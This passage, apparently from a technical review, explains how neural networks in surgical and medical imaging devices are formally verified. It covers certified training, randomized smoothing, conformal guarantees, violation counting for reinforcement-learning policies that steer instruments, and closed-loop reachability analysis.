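The same formula covers smoke if the engineer chooses one fixed image of smoke, s. Blending s into the original image x gives x + λ(s − x), where λ ranges from 0 (a clear view) to 1 (only smoke). Real smoke drifts and thickens unevenly, so proofs for a few chosen smoke images don't cover most of what a camera would record.

Blood raises a different problem because it can hide a vessel completely. The network should then stop giving its original answer, so "the label stays the same" is the wrong property to verify. A better property might require the network to report that the vessel is hidden. The network would need an output for this, and surgeons would have to decide how much blood should trigger it.

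### Camera movement

When a camera moves, edges in the picture move too. If tissue with brightness 0.2 lies next to a steel instrument with brightness 0.9, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes the pixels along the edge by 0.7, or about 179 steps out of 255. A box that allows for this shift must therefore include a very wide range of values for the pixels along every edge.

MetaRoom, a set of 100 queries in the 2026 verification competition, shows how little movement such boxes can cover. According to Ladner and colleagues, its networks assign one of 20 labels to colour pictures of indoor scenes, each 32 by 56 pixels, which gives 5,376 inputs. The designers use a dense cloud of measured points for each scene to calculate what the camera would see from slightly different positions. The lowest and highest values of each pixel during the movement become the limits of the box. The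 camera either shifts along one axis, for example by 10⁻⁵ m, or turns about another, for example by 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees.

A shift of up to 10⁻⁵ m (0.01 mm) either way gives a range 0.02 mm wide, which an endoscope advancing at 10 mm/s crosses in two milliseconds. Between two frames of 30 fps video, it moves 0.33 mm. Covering 10 mm along one axis would take 500 boxes, each with its own proof, and covering 10 mm along all three axes would take 125 million, not counting rotation. An endoscope is usually much closer to the tissue than an indoor robot is to the furniture, so the same shift changes its image more. Surgeons also rarely have a dense point cloud of tissue that moves with every breath.

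The boxes cause part of the difficulty. A shift along one axis has only one parameter, but the box lets 5,376 values vary independently, so it includes images that no camera could take.

### Describing the scene with a second network

Engineers can avoid pixel boxes by using a generative network, which turns a few numbers into a picture. In the competition's cGAN set, the generator receives the distance to a car ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and it produces a camera picture of up to 64 by 64 pixels. A second network estimates the distance from that picture. Together they form one network with only five inputs, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator.

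The same construction could support the vessel-wall property, which took the sensor's error of 0.5 mm for granted. Let G(d, s) be a generated picture of a wall at distance d, where the numbers s control the scene's appearance, and let f be the network that estimates distance from pictures. The property is then

for all d in [0, 20] and s in S: |f(G(d, s)) − d| ≤ 0.5.

A proof would establish the error limit for every picture G can produce from these inputs. If the designers trained G only on pictures without smoke, the proof would not cover pictures with smoke. Engineers would also have to confirm by measurement that G draws a wall at 3 mm when given d = 3. This check is hard, but they can judge generated pictures more easily than a box of pixel values.

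### Certified training and its price

Even for small pixel changes, a network trained in the ordinary way is often difficult to verify or simply not robust. In certified training, developers include the verifier's bounds in the quantity that training minimises. One such method, MTL-IBP, combines two losses:

L = (1 − w)·L_adv + w·L_IBP.

L_adv is the error on a harmful change found by search, and L_IBP is the largest error that interval bounds allow. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much L_IBP counts relative to L_adv. A larger w makes the network easier to verify but tends to lower its accuracy on unaltered images.

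Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with this method for the 2026 competition. Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 pictures per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Standard accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that no change up to ε alters the label. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and TinyImageNet has 200 kinds.

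| Pictures and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

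Training CNN-7 for changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowered its standard accuracy from 83.54% to 57.19%. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range, which many people would hardly notice. This loss of accuracy would be a very serious drawback in a device that distinguishes vessels from fat, because the network would make far more mistakes on ordinary images so that more could be proved about slightly altered ones.

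At 8/255, faster verifiers would help little, because timeouts can account for at most 1.34 of the 21.7 percentage points between CNN-7's standard and certified accuracy. At 2/255, slow verification matters more. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but if every timed-out property were true, it would reach about 74.6%, against 72.6% for the narrower one. In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, and running these one after another on a single machine would take almost 35 days.

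Interval bounds are quick to compute, so a device could also check each frame during surgery and warn the surgeon when it finds no proof. With figures like those at 8/255, however, it could give a correct and proved answer for only about a third of frames.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's layers. It turns a network f into a new classifier g, whose answer is the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the picture:

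g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ν) = c) is largest.

The noise ν shifts each pixel by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. To certify one picture, a program goes through four steps:

1. Make a small batch of noisy copies and pick the most frequent label.
2. Make a large new batch of n copies and count how often f gives that label.
3. Calculate p, a lower confidence bound on the label's probability.
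4. If p is 0.5 or less, give no guarantee. Otherwise, certify the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

The formula comes from the worst way in which the other labels could be arranged. If someone changes the picture by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r/σ standard deviations. The loss is greatest if all the copies with other labels lie in the direction of the movement, beyond a flat boundary. The probability of the original label then falls to

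Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of 0.25 lowers the probability from 99% to no less than about 91%, so the label still wins the vote.

The distance r is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. On a grey scan of 512 by 512 pixels, adding e to every pixel gives a distance of 512e. A radius of 0.58 therefore allows a uniform brightening of 0.0011, less than a third of one brightness step, or a change to a single pixel of more than half the range. A larger σ can extend the radius, but the network must then recognise organs through heavier noise.

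More copies also help, with diminishing returns. If all n copies get the same label and the permitted error rate is 0.001, then pⁿ = 0.001. The 3/n rule follows from the same reasoning with a permitted error rate of 0.05.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | p | Radius for σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

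The guarantee covers every change up to R. The uncertainty comes from the sampling, because an unlucky batch may make p too high and lead the program to certify too large a radius. An error rate of 0.001 limits the chance of this to one in a thousand for each picture.

The guarantee applies to g, not to f alone, so the device has to make noisy copies of each picture and take a vote. With a finite number of copies, the result may occasionally differ from g's answer. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the long running time, for both prediction and certification, as the method's main weakness. If a network takes 5 milliseconds per picture and processes the copies one by one, 1,000 copies take 5 seconds.

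### Outlines of organs

Surgeons often need the outline of an organ rather than one label for the whole image. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so it makes 262,144 decisions on a 512 by 512 scan. With an error rate of 0.001 per decision, smoothing could produce up to 262 false guarantees per scan on average. A stricter rate per pixel solves this, but *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that certifying all pixels this way takes too many samples and that the per-pixel statistics add considerable running time.

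SegCertify, a method from 2021, abstains on every pixel whose top label has a probability below a threshold τ, which is at least 0.5 (*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, 2025). All other pixels share the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75. The pixels without a guarantee probably lie mostly along boundaries, where noise changes labels most easily, and they may be the ones that matter most to a surgeon cutting next to a vessel.

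### Conformal guarantees

Conformal inference also relies on sampling, but its guarantee applies to the original network. Hashemi's group uses it for segmentation. In its simplest form, the method works as follows for one picture:

1. Choose the permitted changes, draw 8,000 changed versions of the picture at random, and run the network on each.
2. Give each version a score, the largest deviation of any output from a central value, relative to that output's usual spread. The central values and spreads come from a separate sample.
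3. Sort the scores and take the second largest as the threshold.
4. Convert the threshold into an interval for every output. A pixel counts as robust if the interval for its original label lies entirely above the intervals for the other labels.

Each score covers all the pixels together, so the method does not have to divide an error rate among them.

To see what the threshold guarantees, consider the 0.1% of possible versions with the highest scores. The threshold is too low only if fewer than two of the 8,000 samples come from this group. On average, eight do, and the chance of getting none or one is

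0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ + 8,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁷⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.003.

With 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of randomly changed versions of this picture produce outputs inside the intervals. The confidence is below 100% because the 8,000 randomly drawn samples could be unrepresentative. Both percentages concern random versions of this one picture, and neither is a proportion of patients.

The remaining 0.1% can include the worst case. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) states that the computed set is not an over-approximation and may omit some outputs. A sample of 8,000 random changes can easily miss an adversarial example, just as random tests can. The guarantee is therefore closer to a bound on the violation rate than to a proof about every input. It also depends on how the samples are drawn. Hashemi's group assumes that all permitted changes are equally likely, which may not hold for a real camera.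 They leave worst-case distributions for future work.

One extreme output can make all the intervals too wide. To reduce this effect, Hashemi's group first draws a separate sample of about 4,000 outputs, compresses them to fewer dimensions, and forms the smallest convex shape that contains them. A step called the clipping block replaces each new output with the nearest point in this shape. The conformal calculation then bounds only the distance between the output and that point, which is usually much smaller than the output's variation. In a check with a million new samples of one street scene, about three in a million fell outside the bounds, far fewer than the permitted one in a thousand. The outputs' actual range was about 53% as wide as the bounds.

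Hashemi's group also compared the simple conformal method with published smoothing results on street scenes, averaging across 200 images. AdaptiveCertify, a successor to SegCertify, leaves fewer pixels without a guarantee.

| σ | τ | Radius | No guarantee, SegCertify | No guarantee, AdaptiveCertify | No guarantee, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
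| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

The conformal method looks about a hundred times better, but its guarantee is weaker. Smoothing covers every change within the radius, while the conformal result in this comparison covers at least 99% of random changes. The conformal figures barely rise when the radius grows almost fivefold, which would be surprising for a worst-case guarantee but is plausible for random changes that largely cancel out.

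### Results on X-rays, retinal scans and video

Hashemi's group applied the clipping-block method to two medical networks. One outlines the lungs in chest X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels and has 14.8 million weights. The other processes scans of blood vessels in the retina, taken from the OCTA-500 collection, at 304 by 304 pixels and has 5.5 million weights. The group tested each network on 200 images. Some experiments allowed changes across the whole image, and others darkened randomly chosen bright pixels, up to 15,726 in one X-ray. Each analysis used 8,000 samples and gave the guarantee described above, 99.9% coverage with 99.7% confidence. The analysis took an average of 5.6 minutes for an X-ray and 9.8 minutes for a retinal scan.

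α,β-CROWN and an earlier version of NNV ran out of memory on both networks, so for these queries the alternative to a probabilistic guarantee was none at all. Several minutes per picture may be acceptable when a surgeon plans an operation from a scan the day before. It is far too slow for live video. Darkened pixels are also a rather artificial disturbance for an X-ray, where a different machine, exposure or posture would probably matter more.

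*CalCErt* (2026) addresses the confidence that a medical image classifier reports along with its label. A well-calibrated classifier is right about as often as its confidence implies, for example in about 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90% confidence. A small change to the image can distort the confidence without changing the label, which may mislead a surgeon who relies on the confidence. *CalCErt* certifies calibration under such changes, a problem it describes as previously unexplored in medical imaging. It also cites earlier work that certifies medical segmentation by combining smoothing with diffusion models, which are networks that can remove noise from an image.

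Tumlin and colleagues extended star sets to short videos and tested a classifier on ten four-frame clips of handwritten digits. For seven clips, the verifier proved that the label would stay the same even if any or all pixels in the four frames changed by up to 3/255. It took less than 40 seconds per clip on average, but could not decide the other three clips because its over-approximation was too loose. The proofs cover every permitted change rather than a sample, but four frames make up only about an eighth of a second of endoscope video, and memory use grows with both the number and size of the frames.

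The same tool has a conformal mode, which gives statistical guarantees instead of proofs. In a test of this mode on an object detector, Tumlin and colleagues obtained three "unsat" verdicts. Such verdicts are normally proofs, but each of these had 99.9% coverage and 99.9% confidence, based on 9,230 samples. A manufacturer that uses the tool has to check which mode produced a result, because a safety file that records only "unsat" would not show the difference.

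## What has been verified for networks that steer surgical instruments?

Two studies from the University of Verona and the Technical University of Catalonia applied verifiers to networks that choose an instrument's movements from a few positions or brightness values. In one, the network controls an instrument that lifts fat off a kidney, and in the other it steers an endoscope through the colon. Both studies took place entirely in simulation.

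Both used reinforcement learning, in which the network controls a simulated instrument and receives a numerical reward after each step. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward. Researchers call the resulting network a policy. A policy can earn a high total even if it occasionally does something dangerous, so a good training score is weak evidence of safety.

### Lifting fat off a kidney

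Surgeons have to pull aside the fat that covers a kidney tumour before they can remove the tumour. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), Pore, Corsi and colleagues trained networks to do this with a simulated arm of the da Vinci surgical robot. The arm moves to the fat near the tumour, grips it and lifts it to a target position. The simulator models the fat as soft tissue and detects when the arm touches an organ.

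The network receives no images. Its eight inputs are the state of the gripper (open or closed), the three coordinates of the instrument tip, the three coordinates of the current target, and the distance between tip and target. The study assumes that scans made before the operation show where the tumour and organs are. Along each axis, the network can move the tip 0.5 mm in either direction or not at all.

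The reward rises as the tip approaches its target. For a policy called Safe-PPO, named after the training algorithm PPO, the group also subtracted 1 whenever the arm touched an organ or the tip left a safe workspace. Unsafe-PPO had no such penalty. The rest of the reward stays between −1 and 0, so the penalty outweighs any progress in the same step. The workspace keeps the tip away from the ribs and spine, but the group deliberately ignored contact with soft tissue near the tumour.

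Eleven properties encode the limits of the workspace, five for the approach and six for the lift. Each covers a box of states and requires an unwanted action to score lower than another action. At the left-hand limit, for example, the unwanted action would be another step to the left.

The group's tool checks a property by using interval propagation to find the range of each action's score over the box. The property holds throughout the box if the unwanted action's highest possible score is below the other action's lowest, and fails throughout if the unwanted action's lowest is above the other's highest. When the ranges overlap, the tool splits the box and checks the parts. The violation rate is the total size of the failing parts divided by the size of the original box.

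The group also tested a version of Safe-PPO from halfway through training and three policies trained with penalties for only some of the limits. The table gives violation rates in per cent. It omits two properties that all six policies satisfied, but the averages include them.

| Limit | Safe-PPO | Unsafe-PPO | Half-trained Safe-PPO | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Policy 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
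| Approach, lower x | 24.4 | 91.4 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 86.7 |
| Approach, upper x | 0.0 | 7.6 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 51.2 | 7.0 |
| Approach, lower z | 9.4 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 40.0 |
| Approach, upper z | 0.0 | 29.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| Lift, lower x | 0.0 | 11.3 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 100.0 | 1.6 |
| Lift, upper x | 0.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lift, lower y | 0.0 | 75.0 | 81.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
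| Lift, upper y | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lift, lower z | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 3.07 | 27.02 | 39.31 | 14.52 | 19.65 | 15.24 |

The penalty reduced the average violation rate from 27% to 3%, with almost no loss of performance. Safe-PPO exposed 41% of the tumour's surface on average, and Unsafe-PPO exposed 42%.

The average does not show where the remaining violations are. Safe-PPO's worst result, 24.4%, is at the limit next to the spine, an obstacle the workspace was partly designed to avoid. Policy 4 has no violations there but fails everywhere at another limit. Pore's group suggests giving more weight to the more dangerous limits.

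Penalising a violation in training also does not guarantee that it disappears. The study reports that the three partly penalised policies had no violations of the limits used in their training, but its table shows 14.3% for Policy 5 at the lower z limit of the approach and 1.6% for Policy 6 at the lower x limit of the lift. Training had penalised both violations.

An entry of 0.0 may not amount to a proof, because a rate below 0.05% would also round to 0.0, and a proof requires that no part of the box fails. The properties also concern the action with the highest score, but the group notes that its policies choose with some randomness. A policy could still occasionally step left at random, even with a proof that "step left" never scores highest.

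As with a cap on a dose, ordinary code could enforce these particular limits by blocking any step that crosses them. Verification is still useful because it shows how often the code would have to override the network. This matters because a network whose steps are repeatedly blocked might get stuck at the limit.

### Is the violation rate a probability?

Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of violating the properties. This is not true in general. Let B be the input region, V the part of it where the property fails, and p(x) the probability density of the states that occur in use. Then

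violation rate = volume(V) / volume(B),

probability of a violation = ∫ p(x) dx over V.

The probability equals the violation rate if states are spread evenly over the region. Otherwise, it can be anything from 0 to 1, since the robot might never enter V or might spend all its time there. If engineers know that p(x) is never more than k times its value under an even spread, the probability is at most k times the violation rate. With k = 10, a violation rate of 3% allows a probability of up to 30%.

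A surgical robot visits some states much more often than others because it heads for a target. Pore's group recorded the states that Safe-PPO reached in 1,000 simulated runs and plotted the tip's position along one axis against its distance from the target. The points lay roughly along a line, and few were in the violating area, so the violation rate probably overstated the danger in these simulations. With a different patient or starting position, the robot might visit the violating states more often.

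The choice of inputs makes the volume even harder to interpret. The positions of the tip and target determine the distance between them, but the group's analysis lets that distance vary separately. If the tip is at (0, 0, 0) and the target at (30, 40, 0), in millimetres, the distance must be 50 mm, but a box can also contain those positions with a distance of 10 mm. The combinations that can occur form a surface with no volume. Most of the 24.4% could therefore be impossible states, or a small violating volume could include many of the states that do occur.

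The chance of a violation per step also differs from the chance per operation. Moving 50 mm along one axis takes 100 steps. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation during the move is about 9.5%.

In a 2026 doctoral thesis from Verona, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, Marzari interprets the rate more carefully, as the probability that an input drawn uniformly at random from the region violates the property. For a statement about patients, the safest result is a proof that the rate is exactly zero, because that proof holds however the states are distributed within the region.

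### Counting violations exactly

An ordinary verifier can stop at the first counterexample. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, ask how many inputs violate the property, which for continuous inputs means what share of the volume. Their exact method uses an ordinary complete verifier and repeats these steps:

1. Search the box for an input that violates the property. If there is none, count the box as safe.
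2. Search it for an input that satisfies the property. If there is none, count the whole box as violating.
3. If both kinds exist, cut the box in half and check each part.

The example network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both readings between −1 and 1, shows how to calculate a violation rate for a limit of 1.5 mm/s. No input with x₁ up to 0.5 exceeds the limit, so splitting the input region at x₁ = 0.5 shows that three quarters of it has no violations. Every input with x₁ above 0.75, including (1, 0), exceeds the limit. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the violating inputs form two small triangles. The total violating area is 0.5625 out of 4, so the violation rate is about 14.1%.

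Rectangular boxes never exactly match the triangles' slanted edges. The method would keep splitting boxes along these edges forever, so Marzari assumes that inputs have a limited number of decimal places.

Counting all the counterexamples is at least as hard as finding one, and usually much harder. The problem is #P-hard, meaning a fast method for it would also quickly count the solutions to any 3-SAT problem. In Marzari's experiments, exact counts for three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units took between 196 and 234 minutes. Counts for networks with five inputs did not finish within 24 hours.

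A later version in the thesis uses linear bounds and checks many boxes at once on a graphics processor. It completed exact counts for three ACAS Xu aircraft networks in about 5 to 12 hours each. For a mobile robot's network with 13 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, it found a violation rate of 22.13% in 5 hours and 41 minutes. Exact counting may therefore be feasible for a tissue-retraction network with eight inputs, although the time also depends on its hidden layers, whose sizes Pore's group does not report.

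### Estimating the count

Marzari and colleagues also developed a faster method, CountingProVe, which calculates limits on the violation rate. One run goes as follows:

1. Draw random inputs and keep those that violate the property.
2. Cut the region at their median along one input, so that about half of them lie on each side.
3. Keep one side at random and discard the other.
4. Repeat until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count.
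5. Double the violating volume found there once for every cut, then divide the result by 2^β, where β is a small safety margin.

Each violating input has a one in two chance of surviving each cut, so the doubling gives the right answer on average, even if the cuts divide the violations unevenly. A single run can still overestimate the rate. Because the estimate is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds 2^β times the true rate with a probability of at most 2^−β.

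The program makes t runs and keeps the lowest result, which is too high only if every run was too high. The probability of that is at most 2^−βt. With β = 0.02 and 350 runs, this bound is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. To get an upper limit, the program uses the same method to estimate the share of inputs that satisfy the property, then subtracts it from 100%.

For one aircraft network, CountingProVe calculated in 246 minutes that the violation rate was between 0.45% and 5.01%. Across 34 such networks, the upper and lower bounds were 2.83 percentage points apart on average, and each calculation took about four hours.

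Simple random sampling seems to estimate the violation rate better, based on another table in the thesis. For the same network and property, a million random inputs gave a violation rate of 0.75% in 0.6 seconds. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives a margin of about 0.16 percentage points at 99% confidence, whatever the true rate. The resulting range, 0.59% to 0.91%, is far narrower than CountingProVe's.

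Sampling cannot prove that the violation rate is zero, however. After a million inputs without a violation, the 3/n rule still allows a rate of up to three in a million. Exact methods are therefore most useful for proving that there are no violations or finding where they occur.

Marzari also describes ε-ProVe, a quick way to list the safe parts of a region. It draws 3,500 random inputs from each box, labels the box safe if all of them satisfy the property, and splits it if only some do. For the aircraft network just mentioned, this took 26.9 seconds and produced 2,462 boxes covering 97.47% of the region. A controller could use this list to stop or hand over to a surgeon when its inputs fall outside the boxes.

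Here, "safe" means that, with the thesis's settings, there is 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of each box violates the property. When Marzari used an exact method to check the boxes for one small network, some contained violations, covering 0.0488% of the volume in one case.

These counting experiments used small test networks, aircraft networks and networks for mobile robots. The thesis's surgical example is the colonoscopy study, where the goal is to find policies with no violations.

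### Steering an endoscope through the colon

In a colonoscopy, a doctor pushes a flexible endoscope through the colon, which can stretch the tissue painfully and occasionally perforate it. Many automatic controllers steer towards the darkest part of the image, where the passage is usually deepest, but at a sharp bend this can bring the tip too close to the inner wall. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023), Corsi, Marzari and colleagues trained networks that do not follow this rule.

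The simulator takes the shapes of four colons from CT scans and models how the soft wall deforms. The endoscope tip is a rigid capsule 36 mm long and 14 mm wide, with a camera. It always moves forward at 3 mm/s, and the network controls only whether it turns up, down, left, right or not at all.

The group divided each camera image into a 4 by 4 grid and gave the network only the average brightness of each square, scaled from 0 to 1. This reduces the input to 16 numbers, which makes verification much easier but discards most of the image. For a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image, each number would average 129,600 pixels, so a small polyp or fold might barely change it.

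The reward was 10 for reaching the end of the colon, with a penalty of 0.01 for each time step in contact with the wall and a further penalty that grew with the remaining distance. On these figures, a policy could touch the wall for 1,000 time steps before the penalties cancelled the reward for finishing. The group therefore compared this standard training with constrained training, which maximises

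R − λ(C − d).

R is the expected reward, C is the expected number of time steps in contact with the wall, and d is the permitted number, which the group set at 500. Training raises the weight λ when C is above d and lowers it when C is below. The constraint limits the average amount of contact but does not forbid contact.

The four properties forbid turning towards a nearby wall, which looks bright because it reflects the endoscope's light. For a wall above the tip, the property is

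if the squares along the top edge are between 0.8 and 1 and all others are between 0 and 0.6, the network does not turn up.

The other three are the same, but for walls below, to the left and to the right. They allow the network to choose any other action.

The group trained 5,000 policies from different random starting weights on the most difficult colon and kept the 300 that reached the end most reliably with the fewest collisions. It then used the verifier VeriNet to check 300 policies for each training method. The table shows how many violated each property.

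| Training | Wall above | Wall below | Wall left | Wall right | Policies with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 300 | 246 | 80 | 167 | 0 |
| Constrained | 221 | 198 | 53 | 161 | 3 |

Both methods reached the end of all four colons 100% of the time. Testing only whether a policy finishes the task would therefore not have revealed that nearly all of the policies could turn towards a wall. In one case, changing the brightness of a single square by 0.18 switched a policy from a safe action to a forbidden one.

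A counterexample consists of 16 brightness values, and some combinations may never occur in a real colon. But Corsi's group found that one standard policy did break the properties in a simulated colon, mostly at sharp bends.

### Using proofs to choose a policy

Only 1% of the constrained policies satisfied all four properties, but a developer needs only one. The group used one of these three policies in its navigation tests. It took a shorter path than the standard policy in three of the four colons, so the group did not have to accept a worse route to get the proofs.

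Choosing a policy by proof also avoids selection bias. If developers test 300 policies and pick the one with the best score, that score will tend to be too high, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. A proved property holds no matter how many policies the developers rejected first.

Finding a policy that meets several requirements may take many attempts. If the properties were independent, about ten of the 300 constrained policies should have satisfied all of them, given how many satisfied each one. Only three did, perhaps because a policy that avoids turning in one direction tends to turn too readily in another. With more properties, there might be no acceptable policy, and the developers would have to change the training.

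The four properties also leave out much of what safe navigation requires. They do not apply if a square has a brightness between 0.6 and 0.8, if the wall is close on two sides at once, or if the whole image is bright, as it might be when the tip faces the wall directly. Even where a property applies, "do not turn" is an allowed action, and the capsule then continues straight ahead at 3 mm/s.

Brightness is only a rough measure of distance, since a stronger lamp or wet tissue could make a distant wall look close. Corsi's group planned further tests with different lighting, fluids, polyps and a moving colon, and experiments on a real robot. The proofs in both Verona studies concern single decisions and, unlike the proofs about the skull-base robot, do not use a physical model of the machine.

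### Robots that work from camera images

The most autonomous experimental robots use much larger networks with far more inputs. A team led by Johns Hopkins University demonstrated one such robot, SRT-H, in 2025 on pig gallbladders outside the body. SRT-H learned from recorded demonstrations and works from camera images. One of its networks chooses the next step of the operation and outputs it as a short instruction in ordinary language. Another turns the instruction and the images into movements.

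The tissue-retraction network has eight inputs and the colonoscopy network has 16, while a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. SRT-H's networks are also transformers, and even the winner of the 2026 verification competition left many queries about far smaller vision transformers undecided. None of the results described so far suggests that a verifier could prove a useful property of SRT-H over its full range of operating conditions.

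Even with a faster verifier, it would still be hard to describe the input region in pixels, which in this case means every picture in which the bile duct is present. The Verona studies avoided this problem by giving their networks positions or average brightness, but a network that removes a gallbladder probably needs more detail.

Catheters and steerable needles may be better candidates for verification, because their controllers can work from a few measurements of the tip's position and direction. Prostheses and exoskeletons that rely on joint angles and forces may be too. The Verona studies did not test any of these devices, and each would need its own properties to verify.

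For a robot like SRT-H, a more realistic target for verification is a small separate program that checks each command before it reaches the motors. Given the instrument's position and the boundary of a forbidden area, the program can block movement across that boundary, however large the network is. Engineers could verify such a program completely. But it would still need the location of the bile duct, which during an operation usually comes from the camera.

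## How does a property of the network become safety of the patient over time?

The proofs about the kidney and colon networks cover one decision at a time, but a patient's safety depends on thousands of decisions in a row. With a plant model of the robot or patient, a proof can cover the whole sequence. It can either trace the closed loop's behaviour for a limited number of steps or use a condition that every step preserves.

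### Following the loop forwards

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach. It usually repeats four steps:

1. Enclose all possible current states in a set, such as a box.
2. Use a verifier's bounds to enclose every command the network could give in those states.
3. Put both sets through the plant model to get a set that contains every possible next state.
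4. Check that this set contains no unsafe state, then start again from it.

Suppose x is an instrument's sideways deviation from its planned path in millimetres, and the robot corrects it by half the network's output u at each step:

x_next = x − 0.5u.

If the network outputs u = x, the deviation halves at each step, so a deviation that starts between −1 and 1 mm lies between −0.5 and 0.5 mm after one step.

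A tool that stores only ranges records that x and u both lie between −1 and 1, so it has to allow for x = 1 together with u = −1. That combination would push the instrument to 1.5 mm, but the network never produces it. The computed range therefore grows by half at each step, while the true range shrinks by half.

| Step | True range (mm) | Range with x and u treated as independent (mm) |
|---|---|---|
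| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 3 | ±0.13 | ±3.4 |
| 4 | ±0.06 | ±5.1 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±7.6 |

If a vessel runs 5 mm from the path, the verification tool reports a possible collision at step 4, even though the instrument is then within 0.1 mm of its intended position. This false alarm comes from the dependency problem, which also loosens interval bounds inside a network. In a closed loop, the problem recurs at every step because each step starts from the previous step's inflated set.

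### Keeping the state and the command together

A zonotope avoids the false combination by describing x and u with the same variable. If x = β and u = β, with β between −1 and 1, then x_next = 0.5β, which is exact.

For a real network, the verifier's description of u contains some error. Let u = x + 0.1β', where β' is a new variable at each step, between −1 and 1. A range of ±r then becomes ±(0.5r + 0.05), so ±1 shrinks to ±0.55 after one step and ±0.13 after five, and it never falls below ±0.1. The errors stay small because the loop reduces deviations. In a loop that increases deviations by 10% per step, an error made now is about 117 times as large after 50 steps.

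Reachable sets also tend to bend, since most plant models and networks are nonlinear, and a zonotope has only flat sides. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore use polynomial zonotopes, which can multiply the shared variables by each other and so describe curved sets. They also replace the straight lines around an unstable ReLU with a parabola. For inputs between −2 and 2, one of their formulas gives

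g(z) = (z + 2)²/8,

which is never below the ReLU and at most 0.5 above it. The zonotope's two parallel lines are 1 apart, so the parabola halves the uncertainty.

Taylor models also use polynomials. They describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers the errors and anything else the polynomial leaves out. Most of the dependence on the starting state stays in the polynomial.

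Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) write in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that reachability proofs rarely cover more than a few hundred time steps. Three hundred steps last half a minute for a surgical controller that acts ten times a second, and 25 hours for an insulin pump that acts every five minutes. The method is therefore better suited to verifying a day of insulin dosing than an hour of surgery.

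### Working backwards from the harm

Another form of reachability works backward from the failure states to find every state from which the loop could enter them within a given time. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives each state a value, which is the smallest margin to failure along the worst possible course of events. If the value is zero or less, failure is possible from that state.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) adapt this method to controllers with imperfect sensors. They assume the controller sees the true state plus an error of limited size. For a neural network, a verifier bounds the command over all the readings possible at a given true state, and the analysis assumes the worst command in that range. For example, the toy speed controller that slows an instrument near a vessel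 wall may command anything from 0.5 to 1.5 mm/s when the true distance is 3 mm and the sensor error is up to 0.5 mm. The analysis uses whichever of these speeds leads closest to failure.

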